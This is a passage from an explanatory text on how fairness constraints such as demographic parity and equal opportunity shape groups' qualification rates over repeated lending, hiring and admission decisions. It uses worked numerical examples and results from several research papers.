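There are two stable equilibria, at 30% and 70%. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the range of starting points that lead to it, and the two basins meet at 50%. Group A starts at 60% and rises to 70%, while group B starts at 40% and falls to 30%. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, even though both groups respond to the employer in the same way.

Mouzannar and colleagues consider several equilibria more realistic than a single one. Their example has three stable levels, so two groups can end up in nine combinations, and the groups are at the same level in only three of them.

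The table shows what happens to the same two groups with and without demographic parity. Each cell gives group A's qualification rate, then group B's.

| Policy | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 60%, 40% | 65%, 35% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 70%, 30% |
| Parity by accepting fewer of A | 60%, 40% | 45%, 35% | 37.5%, 32.5% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity by accepting more of B, if all acceptances encourage people | 60%, 40% | 65%, 55% | 67.5%, 62.5% | 70%, 70% |
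| Parity by accepting more of B, if only acceptances of qualified people do | 60%, 40% | 65%, 35% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 70%, 30% |

### Accepting fewer of group A

When the employer takes this route, it treats group B exactly as it would have without the constraint, so group B still falls to 30%. Group A now faces the same acceptance rates as group B, and therefore the same f₁ and f₀. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

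next gap = (f₁ − f₀) × current gap.

In the example, f₁ − f₀ is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5, so the gap halves each round.

To prove that this route leads to equality when there are several equilibria, Mouzannar and colleagues assume "status quo bias", meaning that at any given acceptance rates, qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified (f₁ is never below f₀). Without this assumption, the groups could swap places every round and never converge. The proof also requires that group B doesn't start exactly on the border between two basins.

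The groups become equal because group A falls to group B's level, and group B gains nothing. The employer's long-run profit is no higher than without the constraint, and often lower. With 500 applicants from each group, profit falls from 500 units a round to 300.

Setting a minimum instead of requiring equality can prevent this kind of levelling down. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes a proposal by Mittelstadt and colleagues to limit the harm to any group, for example by capping the rate at which a decision-maker wrongly rejects its members. In the example, a floor of 60% on both groups' acceptance rates would prevent the employer from levelling down. The employer would then have to accept more of group B, which has its own risks.

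### Accepting more of group B

If the employer accepts more of group B, group A's treatment doesn't change, so its qualification rate still rises to 70%. If group B catches up, it also reaches 70%, and the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the constraint. When group A makes up 80% of the 1,000 applicants, the employer's long-run profit rises from 620 to 700 units a round.

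But group B may not catch up. Although the employer accepts both groups at the same overall rate, everyone it accepts from group A is qualified, while some of those it accepts from group B are not. If people care only about the overall rate, though, both groups again have the same f₁ and f₀, so the gap closes as before. *Dynamic fairness* (2019) has a similar result. In its model, a group's mean score depends on its past acceptance rates, whose influence fades over time, and demographic parity always leads to a single stable state in which the groups are equal.

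The outcome can change if people care who gets accepted. In the last row of the table, accepting unqualified people does nothing to encourage the rest of group B, and the group's qualified share falls to 30%, as it would without the constraint. The employer must then accept 40 unqualified people out of every 100 in group B each round, and its profit settles at 460. The acceptance rates are equal, but the gap in qualifications is twice as large as it was at the start.

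So the same constraint, with people responding the same way, can leave everyone at 30% if the groups are equal in size and at 70% if group B is a small minority. A regulator who didn't know whether institutions were accepting more of one group or fewer of the other could easily conclude, wrongly, that a constraint that succeeded in one region would also succeed in another.

### When parity prevents equality

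In some populations, the groups would become equal without any constraint. Mouzannar and colleagues show that demographic parity can prevent this, but only if the institution complies by accepting more of group B.

Suppose that 80% of qualified people normally stay qualified and 30% of unqualified people become qualified. The qualified share of every group then moves toward 60%, wherever it starts. But if the employer accepts unqualified people who make up more than 10% of a group, the other members see less point in making an effort, and the two rates drop to 70% and 20%.

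Group A is at 60% and group B is at 40%. Without a constraint, group B would rise to 50%, then 55%, and eventually 60%. Under parity, the employer accepts 20 unqualified people out of every 100 in group B. Group B's next qualification rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 40%. The constraint keeps group B at 40% for as long as it is in place, and the persistent gap makes the constraint seem still necessary.

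Accepting fewer of group A would not have this effect. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that groups that would converge under their condition for natural equality still converge when the institution does this, although its profit is the same or lower in every round. Montaseri and Gohari find that fines can also prevent groups from becoming equal naturally, and identify conditions that rule this out.

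### When parity raises long-run profit

Accepting more of group B can also increase the institution's total profit, even if the groups would have become equal anyway. The institution loses money on unqualified people in the early rounds, but it gains more qualified applicants if group B improves faster. Mouzannar and colleagues find that total profit rises if the gap would otherwise close slowly and the constraint makes it close much faster.

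The employer has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and the initial gap is 20 points. Suppose the gap would shrink by 10% a round without the constraint and by 50% with it. Over all rounds, the employer loses 160 units by accepting 80 unqualified people from group B, but gains 320 units because it gets 320 more qualified people from group B than it would without the constraint. If the constraint shrank the gap by only 25% a round, the employer would accept 160 unqualified people and get only 240 more qualified ones, for a net loss of 80 units.

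Even in the favourable case, the employer is 80 units worse off after the first round and doesn't come out ahead until the ninth. An employer that considers only immediate profit wouldn't choose this voluntarily, and one that heavily discounts future profits or expects its applicants to go to competitors might not either.

Jabbari and Wang (2026) find a similar contrast in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* with a different fairness requirement, a limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores. In a single round, meeting this limit can eliminate almost all of the decision-maker's gain, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the loss can be small if the decision-maker invests in people whose scores are likely to improve.

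### The mismatch dispute

Some critics of affirmative action argue that students who enter a college much less prepared than their classmates learn less than they would have at a less selective one. This is called the mismatch hypothesis. In one of its best-known statements, *A Systemic Analysis of Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* (2004), Sander argued that racial preferences in admissions had large effects of this kind on Black law students. If the hypothesis is right, accepting more people from a disadvantaged group could reduce the number who eventually qualify.

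Mouzannar and colleagues conclude that either side could be right, depending on whether accepting more of group B leads to equality. Whether it does depends on f₁ and f₀, which the model takes as given. In the table above, group B ended at 70% or 30% depending only on how people responded when the employer accepted unqualified applicants. The two sides can therefore use the model to see what they need to establish, but they need evidence about real students to settle which of them is right.

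The model also fits the dispute imperfectly. The mismatch hypothesis is about the students a college admits, whereas in the model an unqualified person has the same chance of becoming qualified whether the institution accepts or rejects them. A fall in group B's qualification rate could mean that admitted students learned less, or that next year's applicants had less reason to prepare. The first problem might call for better teaching support, and the second for clearer admission standards.

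### What the model leaves out

The employer in these examples can accept as many people as it likes, so it can reach parity by accepting more of one group or fewer of the other. A college with a fixed number of places to fill has to do both. If it has 560 places for the 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, parity requires it to accept 56% of each group, which means turning away 32 qualified people from group A and accepting 32 unqualified people from group B.

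There is also only one institution, whereas *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) considers several that select from a shared pool. In the simplest version, a slight preference for under-represented applicants increases their share of the pool until it reaches the institutions' target. In more complex versions, institutions that fail to coordinate can reduce that share.

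Zhang and colleagues object that institutions usually can't see who is qualified. This may matter less in a single round, where Montaseri and Gohari show that an institution can treat each applicant's expected value as the true one and make the same choices. But over many rounds it matters who was actually qualified, because a bank that lowers its threshold accepts some people who will repay and some who won't, and those who repay may respond differently from those who don't.

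Zhang and colleagues also question the assumption that both groups respond identically. If they don't, equal treatment may not close the gap. Suppose unqualified people improve equally often in both groups, but qualified people lapse more often in group B, perhaps because they have less family wealth to fall back on. Group B will then settle at a lower level of qualification, even if the institution always accepts both groups at the same rates.

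## Whether acceptance helps people become qualified or weakens their motivation

The long-run effect of a fairness constraint depends on how acceptance affects people's later qualifications. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, as long as scores work the same way in both groups, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap between them if acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, and widen it if acceptance makes them less likely to be.

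A loan, job or college place can help someone become qualified by providing money, training or confidence, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect. But someone who has just been accepted may also see less reason to keep improving, which they call the lack-of-motivation effect. Both effects can occur in the same person and partly offset each other, and the model includes only the net result.

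The effect of acceptance is always measured against that of rejection, so the lack-of-motivation effect can dominate even if acceptance does no damage. If rejected applicants pay off their debts to do better next time, accepting them removes that pressure. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) simulates two responses to rejection. In one version, people denied a loan work to improve their credit scores. In the other, their scores fall, perhaps because they can't pay for the education they need.

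### Four transition probabilities

The lender sees only scores and sets a threshold for each group. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and on the decision:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | T₁₁ | T₁₀ |
| Unqualified now | T₀₁ | T₀₀ |

Each group has its own four transition probabilities, which stay the same from round to round. They cover everything that affects a person's prospects after the decision, such as willingness to make an effort, the cost of that effort and support from the community. The leg-up effect dominates if T₁₁ is at least T₁₀ and T₀₁ is at least T₀₀. The lack-of-motivation effect dominates if both inequalities are reversed.

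If the lender accepts a share q₁ of a group's qualified members and a share q₀ of its unqualified members, then

f₁ = q₁T₁₁ + (1 − q₁)T₁₀ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified, and

f₀ = q₀T₀₁ + (1 − q₀)T₀₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the next qualification rate is αf₁ + (1 − α)f₀, as in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, but people respond only to their own result. A conference reviewer considered this a limitation, because people may also react to how a policy affects their whole group.

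At equilibrium, as many people lose their qualifications as gain them, so α(1 − f₁) = (1 − α)f₀. Solving for α gives

α = f₀ / (1 − f₁ + f₀).

If the lender keeps its acceptance rates fixed, this equation gives the long-run qualification rate directly. In the full model, the lender recalculates its thresholds every round, so the equation has to hold at the thresholds the lender would choose at that value of α.

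### One constraint in two populations

The effect of people's responses is easiest to see if the acceptance rates are set by hand and have nothing to do with qualification, as though the lender drew lots. Then q₁ and q₀ both equal the overall acceptance rate, q. Here are two made-up populations:

| Dominant effect | Group | T₀₀ | T₀₁ | T₁₀ | T₁₁ | Long-run α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | A | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.3 + 0.4q |
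| Leg-up | B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.2 + 0.4q |
| Lack of motivation | A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.6 − 0.4q |
| Lack of motivation | B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 − 0.4q |

For group A in the leg-up population, f₁ is 0.65 + 0.2q and f₀ is 0.15 + 0.2q. The denominator, 1 − f₁ + f₀, is therefore 0.5 at any acceptance rate, and (0.15 + 0.2q) / 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4q. The other rows work the same way.

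Suppose the lender accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and a new law then makes it accept 45% of both.

| Dominant effect | Acceptance rates (A, B) | Long-run α, group A | Long-run α, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 50%, 40% | 50% | 36% | 14 points |
| Leg-up | 45%, 45% | 48% | 38% | 10 points |
| Lack of motivation | 50%, 40% | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Lack of motivation | 45%, 45% | 42% | 32% | 10 points |

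In both populations, the groups' different transition probabilities account for 10 points of the gap. Accepting group A more often adds 4 points where acceptance helps people become qualified, and subtracts 4 where it weakens their motivation. Equal acceptance rates remove only the effect of the lender's decisions, so they narrow the gap from 14 points to 10 in the first population and widen it from 6 to 10 in the second.

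If the two populations were neighbouring towns, a regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would see the same thing in both, because each town would start with a 10-point gap between groups and the law would eliminate it.

The constraint raises group B's qualification rate by 2 points in the leg-up population. In the other population, it lowers group B's rate by 2 points, and group A becomes more qualified instead.

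Each group moves half the remaining distance to its new equilibrium each round, because f₁ − f₀ is 0.5 throughout. Over the first three rounds, the gap in the leg-up population shrinks from 14 points to 12, 11 and 10.5, while the gap in the other population grows from 6 to 8, 9 and 9.5.

In this example, the common acceptance rate changes both groups' qualification rates but not the gap between them. If the lender accepts 50% of each group instead of 40%, the qualification rates in the leg-up population settle at 50% and 40% instead of 46% and 36%. In the lack-of-motivation population, they settle at 40% and 30% instead of 44% and 34%.

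### When the lender chooses the thresholds

A real lender doesn't draw lots. For one that chooses the most profitable thresholds in each round, Zhang and colleagues prove a general result, their Theorem 4, under three conditions:

- qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, so the groups differ only in their transition probabilities;
- the same effect, leg-up or lack of motivation, dominates in both groups;
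- each policy leads to only one equilibrium.

If the leg-up effect dominates, meaning acceptance mostly helps people become qualified, the long-run gap between the groups under demographic parity or equal opportunity is no larger than under the unconstrained policy. If the lack-of-motivation effect dominates, meaning acceptance mostly weakens people's motivation, the gap is no smaller than under the unconstrained policy. In both cases, the group that would be behind without the constraint stays behind.

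They give the example of college admission tests. Equally qualified applicants may get similar scores regardless of family income, but richer applicants can afford to put more into improving after a rejection. If scores also related differently to qualification in the two groups, a fairness constraint could even disrupt an equality the groups would otherwise have reached.

To see why the theorem holds, we can start with a lender that faces no constraint. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and that a certain score is three times as common among qualified people as among unqualified people. The odds that someone with this score is qualified are 3 × 60/40, or 4.5 to 1 (82%), in group A and 3 × 40/60, or 2 to 1 (67%), in group B. A lender that needs a 75% chance of success to break even would accept the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B, so it sets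 a higher threshold for group B.

Both constraints push these thresholds towards each other. Under demographic parity, the success probabilities of the last people accepted from each group, weighted by group size, must average to the break-even point. With groups of equal size, the lender might stop at 85% in group A and 65% in group B. At any qualification rates, it therefore accepts more of group B and fewer of group A than it would without the constraint. Equal opportunity works in the same direction. It reduced lending to group B in the earlier example, where inequality within that group was high, but it can't do so here because the score distributions are the same.

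If acceptance helps people become qualified, the constraint raises group B's qualification rate by accepting more of its members and lowers group A's by accepting fewer. If acceptance weakens motivation, group B's rate falls and group A's rises. The lender then adjusts its thresholds to the new rates, but this provably does not undo the change. In the first case, both groups' rates end up between their two unconstrained levels, with A's still higher. In the second, A's rate ends up above its unconstrained level and B's below its own.

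Zhang and colleagues show that there is only one equilibrium if acceptance has a small enough effect on people's later chances, so the theorem is most certain to apply where decisions have little effect.

They also calculated the long-run gap for 18 randomly generated sets of transition probabilities, nine for each effect. The groups were the same size, and the lender's break-even point was 50%. The table shows the sets in which demographic parity made the smallest, median and largest difference, with the gaps in percentage points.

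| Dominant effect | Difference made by parity | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | Smallest | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Leg-up | Median | 19.1 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| Leg-up | Largest | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Lack of motivation | Smallest | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Lack of motivation | Median | 19.8 | 21.8 | 25.7 |
| Lack of motivation | Largest | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |

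Neither constraint closed the gap in any of the leg-up sets, and the improvement was small in most of them. In all 18 sets, demographic parity changed the gap more than equal opportunity did, whether the gap narrowed or widened. Equal opportunity therefore looks like the more cautious choice for a regulator who doesn't know which effect dominates, at least in populations like these.

### The same division in another model

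Montaseri and Gohari reached similar conclusions with their model of fines, in which both groups have the same transition probabilities. In their example of the lack-of-motivation effect, accepting a person is worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution. Acceptance affects only people at −1, who become more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to improve.

Without a fine, the two groups in the example become equal. A small fine doesn't change this, and a large one forces the institution to accept both groups at the same rate. But with an intermediate fine, the groups never become equally qualified, and the difference in acceptance rates ends up larger than at the start. At that level, the institution gains by accepting people from group B at −1 but not at −2. People at −1 are the unqualified people closest to qualifying, and acceptance moves them further from it.

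They also prove a more reassuring result for the leg-up effect. Suppose acceptance never makes people less likely to move up a level or more likely to move down one, and nobody moves more than one level per round. Then the only possible equilibrium is one in which the groups are equally qualified, whatever the size of the fine. The proof doesn't establish that the groups will reach this state, but they converged in all 100 simulations that met these conditions. The simulations started from the grades of real law students and used random transition probabilities.

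When Montaseri and Gohari dropped these conditions and set a moderate fine, the difference in acceptance rates ended up larger than at the start in 7 of 20 random simulations. This suggests that you don't have to choose the numbers very carefully to find a case where a fine backfires. It doesn't show how often that would happen in reality, because nobody measured those transition probabilities.

### When qualified and unqualified people respond differently

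Acceptance may help one kind of applicant and harm the other. A loan, for instance, may help borrowers who repay it and set back those who default, so that T₁₁ is higher than T₁₀ but T₀₁ is lower than T₀₀. The reverse is also possible, for example if a job teaches unskilled workers new skills but lets skilled workers put in less effort.

Zhang and colleagues found that no general comparison of the constraints is possible in these mixed cases, because slight changes in the scores or the transition probabilities can reverse the result. Lowering a threshold lets in both qualified and unqualified people, so the effect on the group depends on the proportions. Take a group with T₁₁ = 0.8, T₁₀ = 0.6, T₀₁ = 0.1 and T₀₀ = 0.3, and three made-up thresholds:

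| Threshold | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Long-run α |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 52% |
| Low | 90% | 50% | 48% |

A constraint that moved the lender from the high threshold to the medium one would help this group, but moving to the low threshold would leave the group worse off than before. This is the long-run counterpart of Liu and colleagues' outcome curve, which also rises and then falls as the lender accepts more people.

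Theorem 4 also doesn't cover populations in which acceptance helps one group and demotivates the other. Suppose group A responds as in the leg-up example above and group B as in the lack-of-motivation example. If the acceptance rate changes from 50% to 45% for group A and from 40% to 45% for group B, the qualified share of group A falls from 50% to 48% because it receives fewer acceptances, and that of group B falls from 34% to 32% because it receives more. Both groups are worse off, but the gap is still 16 points. If the responses were reversed, both groups would gain 2 points and the gap would stay at 4.

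### Rates that never settle

Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the thresholds change smoothly with the qualification rates and no transition is certain or impossible. Even then, the population may never reach an equilibrium.

The lack-of-motivation effect is especially likely to make the qualification rate oscillate. When many people in a group are qualified, the lender lowers its threshold and accepts more of them, so fewer are qualified in the next round. The lender then becomes stricter, and the qualification rate recovers. If people respond strongly enough, the rate overshoots the equilibrium every time.

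For example, suppose a lender accepts 90% of a group when more than half of its members are qualified and 10% otherwise, again by drawing lots. Among the people it accepts, 20% of the qualified stay qualified and 10% of the unqualified become qualified. Among those it rejects, 90% of the qualified stay qualified and 80% of the unqualified become qualified. A group that starts at 70% qualified falls to 24%, rises to 75%, and then alternates between about 25% and 75%. If the acceptance rate changed steeply but smoothly instead of jumping, there would be an equilibrium at 50%, but the group would keep overshooting it. An evaluation of this lender's policy could find success or failure depending on the year.

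Under the leg-up effect, a rise in qualifications leads to more acceptances, which raise qualifications further. This feedback can produce several equilibria, but it makes qualification rates less likely to oscillate.

Zhang and colleagues observed such swings in a simulation based on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The data covered 5,278 people, 60% of them African American and 40% white, with initial reoffending rates of 52.3% and 39.1% respectively. In this simulation, a "qualified" person is one who reoffends and an "accepted" person is one whom the court incarcerates, so the lack-of-motivation effect means that incarceration makes people less likely to reoffend.

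They trained a classifier to predict reoffending, with no fairness constraint. In each round, the classifier's decisions changed the reoffending rate, and they resampled the original data to match the new rate. They tried 125 sets of transition probabilities for each type of response. They also tested a lower threshold, which means more incarceration, and a higher one, which means less. The last two columns of the table cover only the sets in which the rates settled.

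| Assumed effect of incarceration | Sets in which rates oscillated | Sets in which more incarceration lowered reoffending | Sets in which less incarceration lowered reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces reoffending (lack of motivation) | 29% | 100% | 0% |
| Increases reoffending (leg-up) | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Reduces it among reoffenders, increases it among others | 0% | 28% | 37% |
| Increases it among reoffenders, reduces it among others | 6% | 63% | 79% |

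The reoffending rate in the first row oscillates as described above. A high rate leads to more incarceration, which by assumption lowers the rate, so the classifier recommends less incarceration and the rate rises again. But most of the systems settled if incarceration reduced people's chance of reoffending by no more than half. In the last row, both raising and lowering the threshold must have reduced reoffending in many of the sets, so one can predict little in the mixed cases.

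In the simulation they first submitted, Zhang and colleagues assumed that incarceration makes people less likely to reoffend. Two reviewers objected, citing contrary research. One of them added that courts use COMPAS to inform decisions about pretrial detention, not prison sentences, and that there is evidence such detention increases reoffending. The published version reports all four types of response, although its appendix still treats the lack-of-motivation effect as the natural assumption for reoffending.

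The reviewers' objection matters a great deal for policy. The simulation favours more incarceration in every stable case if incarceration reduces reoffending, and less in almost every case if it increases reoffending. The simulation can't show which assumption is right, because Zhang and colleagues chose the transition probabilities themselves. It is also unclear how often such swings would occur in practice, since the model updates everyone at once, whereas real decisions are spread over time, which would probably dampen them.

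### Changing the thresholds

Zhang and colleagues propose three ways to improve on a myopic policy under a fairness constraint. One keeps the constraint but gives up some immediate profit. The lender should start from the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the constraint, then lower them if the leg-up effect dominates or raise them if the lack-of-motivation effect dominates. Both groups then become more qualified in the long run.

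In the worked example, raising the common acceptance rate from 45% to 60% in the leg-up population increases the two groups' qualification rates from 48% and 38% to 54% and 44%. In the lack-of-motivation population, lowering the acceptance rate from 45% to 30% increases them from 42% and 32% to 48% and 38%, but a third of the people who would otherwise have been accepted are rejected. The gap between the groups stays at 10 points in both populations.

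Zhang and colleagues prove that slightly lower thresholds can increase a lender's long-run average profit in a case where the leg-up effect dominates, the constraint is equal opportunity and both groups have the same score distributions. Valdrighi and colleagues reason similarly about lending just below the break-even point.

The lender could instead drop the constraint and choose a separate policy for each group to make them equally qualified. Whether this is possible depends on which qualification rates each group can reach. A group's rate settles at T₀₀ / (1 − T₁₀ + T₀₀) if the lender rejects everyone and at T₀₁ / (1 − T₁₁ + T₀₁) if it accepts everyone. When either the leg-up or the lack-of-motivation effect dominates, threshold policies can bring the rate to any level between these two.

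In the leg-up example, group A's qualification rate can reach any value from 30% to 70% and group B's any value from 20% to 60%, so the two rates can be equal at any value from 30% to 60%. To bring both to 50%, the lender would accept 50% of group A and 75% of group B. In the lack-of-motivation example, the lender could bring both to 40% by accepting 50% of group A and only 25% of group B. Few people would consider this fair to group B, even though it makes the groups equally qualified.

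If the ranges don't overlap, no pair of threshold policies can make the groups equal. For example, with transition probabilities of T₀₀ = 0.05, T₀₁ = 0.10, T₁₀ = 0.55 and T₁₁ = 0.60, group B would settle at 20% even if the lender accepted everyone, while group A in the leg-up example would settle at 30% even if the lender rejected everyone.

The result of Zhang and colleagues doesn't account for what is lost in reaching equality. A policy can often make groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. In the leg-up example, the lender could bring both groups to 30% by rejecting all of group A and accepting a quarter of group B.

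Separate thresholds may also be illegal. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) models a mortgage lender that must use the same threshold for everyone. In the model, an on-time payment improves a borrower's chance of repaying in future, a late one reduces it, and rejection leaves it unchanged. Under some conditions, every possible threshold either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. This can happen when the better-off group has more people with a high chance of repaying, because those people gain the most from getting a loan.

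### Changing how people respond

Zhang and colleagues' third proposal is to raise the transition probabilities themselves by supporting people after they are accepted or rejected. They cite research on group lending in which training and good leadership improved repayment. Raising any of the four probabilities raises the group's long-run qualification rate, whichever effect dominates.

But this doesn't establish that the gap will narrow, as Zhang and Hosoi point out. Suppose both groups in the leg-up example have an acceptance rate of 45%, and a support programme raises T₁₁ by 10 percentage points in each. The qualified share rises from 48% to 53% in group A and from 38% to 42% in group B, so the gap grows from 10 points to 11. Group A benefits more because it starts with a larger share of qualified members, and the programme helps only people who are both qualified and accepted. If the programme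 were open only to group B, the gap would shrink to about 6 points.

In both worked examples, each of group B's four transition probabilities is 5 percentage points below group A's. With equal acceptance rates, a 10-point gap between the groups remains. Support that made up the difference in transition probabilities would close that gap completely, whether acceptance helped people become qualified or weakened their motivation.

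Zhang and Hosoi study one such intervention, reducing the financial damage that a late payment does to a borrower. They compare reducing it for everyone with reducing it only for the disadvantaged group, and find that the targeted version can be the better choice even for a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality.

A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues noted that a programme to support qualified people who were rejected would first have to find them, which can be hard because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have succeeded. Offering help to every rejected applicant would avoid this problem but would cost more.

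Measuring the transition probabilities is difficult for the same reason. To apply Theorem 4, a regulator needs to know only whether acceptance raises or lowers people's later chances of being qualified, not by how much. But finding this out still requires comparing accepted and rejected people who were equally qualified at the time. Rateike and colleagues say that researchers can estimate transition probabilities from records that follow people over time if the number of possible states is limited. They warn that relying on experts' assumptions when such records are missing can lead to confirmation bias.

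## When scores mean different things in different groups

In the populations covered by Theorem 4, the groups respond differently to decisions, but a given score means the same thing in each group. The reverse can also happen. For example, a college admission test might underrate applicants from one group even though both groups respond the same way to being admitted or rejected.

A score can mean the same thing in both groups in two senses. People with the same score may be equally likely to succeed, or equally qualified people may have the same distribution of scores. If the groups' qualification rates differ, an imperfect score can't have both properties. In the pool of 400 loan applicants at the start, the score had the first property, so it lacked the second. Of the qualified people, 50% in group A scored 700, but only 18% in group B did. The theorems below are about the second property.

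### When a constraint disrupts equality

In some populations, the groups would become equally qualified without a fairness constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that demographic parity and equal opportunity each preserve this equality if and only if the groups' score distributions match.

The first half holds because a lender facing equally qualified groups with matching scores uses one threshold for both, which already satisfies both constraints. (Parity kept group B at 40% in an earlier example, but that population had more than one equilibrium, which Theorem 3 rules out.)

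Now suppose that qualified people in group B tend to get lower scores. Half of each group is qualified at first, and the lender accepts 80% of the qualified people in group A but 60% of those in group B. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender raises group A's threshold and lowers group B's until it accepts 70% of the qualified people in each group.

| Policy | Qualified people accepted (A, B) | Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | Long-run α, leg-up (A, B) | Long-run α, lack of motivation (A, B) |
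|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 80%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 70%, 70% | 12%, 32% | 46%, 54% | 53%, 47% |

In the leg-up column, a loan adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of being qualified in the next round. After a rejection, that chance is 60% for qualified people and 20% for unqualified people in group A, and 62% and 22% in group B. Without the constraint, group B gets fewer loans, but its slightly higher chances after a rejection exactly make up for that. The constraint gives group B more loans, so group B pulls ahead. In the last column, a loan subtracts 20 points, and the chances after a rejection are 80% and 40% in group A and 78% and 38% in group B. There, the extra loans leave group B behind. The table holds the acceptance rates fixed. A lender that kept adjusting its thresholds would produce different figures, but the groups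 still wouldn't be equal.

This kind of equality occurs only if the difference in responses happens to cancel out the difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues consider natural inequality more common. They also call a fairness constraint unnecessary when the groups would become equal anyway, which seems hasty. In the example, the unconstrained lender would keep turning away 40% of the qualified people in group B and 20% of those in group A indefinitely. Someone who cares about how lenders treat qualified applicants might accept a gap of a few points to end that disparity.

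### When only unqualified people's scores differ

Theorem 5 is about groups that would not become equal by themselves. It assumes that both groups have the same transition probabilities, that acceptance gives people a leg-up, and that qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. It also assumes that unqualified people are more likely to have low scores in group B than in group A, and that the lender gains enough from a repaid loan, relative to its loss on a default, to set fairly low thresholds.

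This puts group B behind even though its scores separate qualified from unqualified people more clearly. Because of that clearer separation, people with a given low score are more likely to be unqualified in group B than in group A. A lender whose thresholds fall in this low range therefore demands a higher score from group B. It turns away more of the group's qualified and unqualified people, and all of them miss the advantage a loan would have given them.

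Equal opportunity requires the same threshold for both groups, because qualified people's scores are distributed the same way in each. This threshold lies between the two unconstrained ones, so group B gains acceptances and group A loses them, which narrows the gap. Group B can't overtake group A, because the lender treats qualified people in both groups the same but accepts fewer unqualified people from group B.

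Demographic parity goes further and requires the lender to lower group B's threshold below group A's, because with a common threshold it would still accept a smaller share of group B overall. The lender then accepts a larger share of the qualified people in group B than in group A. Depending on the score distributions, this either narrows the gap between the groups or puts group B ahead.

In a made-up example, rejected people who are qualified now have a 60% chance of being qualified next time, and rejected people who aren't have a 10% chance. Acceptance raises both chances by 20 percentage points.

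| Policy | Qualified people accepted (A, B) | Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | Long-run α, group A | Long-run α, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90%, 70% | 56%, 14% | 49% | 33% |
| Equal opportunity | 80%, 80% | 46%, 21% | 44% | 37% |
| Demographic parity | 72%, 88% | 41%, 30% | 42% | 42% |

Demographic parity closes the gap completely here because acceptance helps qualified and unqualified people equally. If acceptance adds d to everyone's chance of being qualified, the next qualification rate is

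αT₁₀ + (1 − α)T₀₀ + dq,

which depends on the overall acceptance rate q but not on who gets accepted. Groups with the same transition probabilities and the same q therefore end up at the same level. If acceptance added 25 points for qualified people and 15 for unqualified people, the acceptance rates in the last row would put group B slightly ahead, at 45% to 42%.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the long-run gap for nine randomly generated populations that met the conditions of Theorem 5. Without a constraint, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 26.4 percentage points. Equal opportunity reduced it in every case, but the largest remaining gap was 17.4 points. Demographic parity left a gap of less than 0.2 points in all nine, and in five of these group B overtook group A by less than 0.1 points. The reversal that the theorem allows was negligible in these populations, but the theorem does not limit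 its size.

### The simulation on credit scores

Zhang and colleagues also simulated repeated lending with the 2003 credit data. White borrowers made up 88% of the population and Black borrowers 12%, with initial repayment rates of 76% and 34%. For each group, they fitted one curve to the scores of people who repaid and another to the scores of people who defaulted. They kept these curves fixed while the repayment rates changed.

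In the first set of simulations, both groups had the same transition probabilities. T₀₀ was 10% and T₁₁ was 90%, while T₁₀ and T₀₁ each took five values from 10% to 90%, so acceptance never reduced anyone's chances. Black borrowers stayed behind throughout. Demographic parity generally brought the groups to about the same repayment rate. Equal opportunity did too when T₁₀ was large enough, meaning that good borrowers usually stayed good even if the lender refused them. But when T₁₀ was small, equal opportunity widened the gap as T₀₁ rose.

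In a second set, Zhang and colleagues gave Black borrowers lower transition probabilities, and the gap grew further.

The widening under equal opportunity doesn't contradict Theorem 5, because the theorem doesn't apply to these data. The groups responded identically and acceptance helped people, but the theorem also requires that people who repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) shows that Black borrowers who didn't default tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who didn't default, across the whole range. Hardt and colleagues had already found that a single threshold would make these Black borrowers much less likely than their white counterparts to get a loan.

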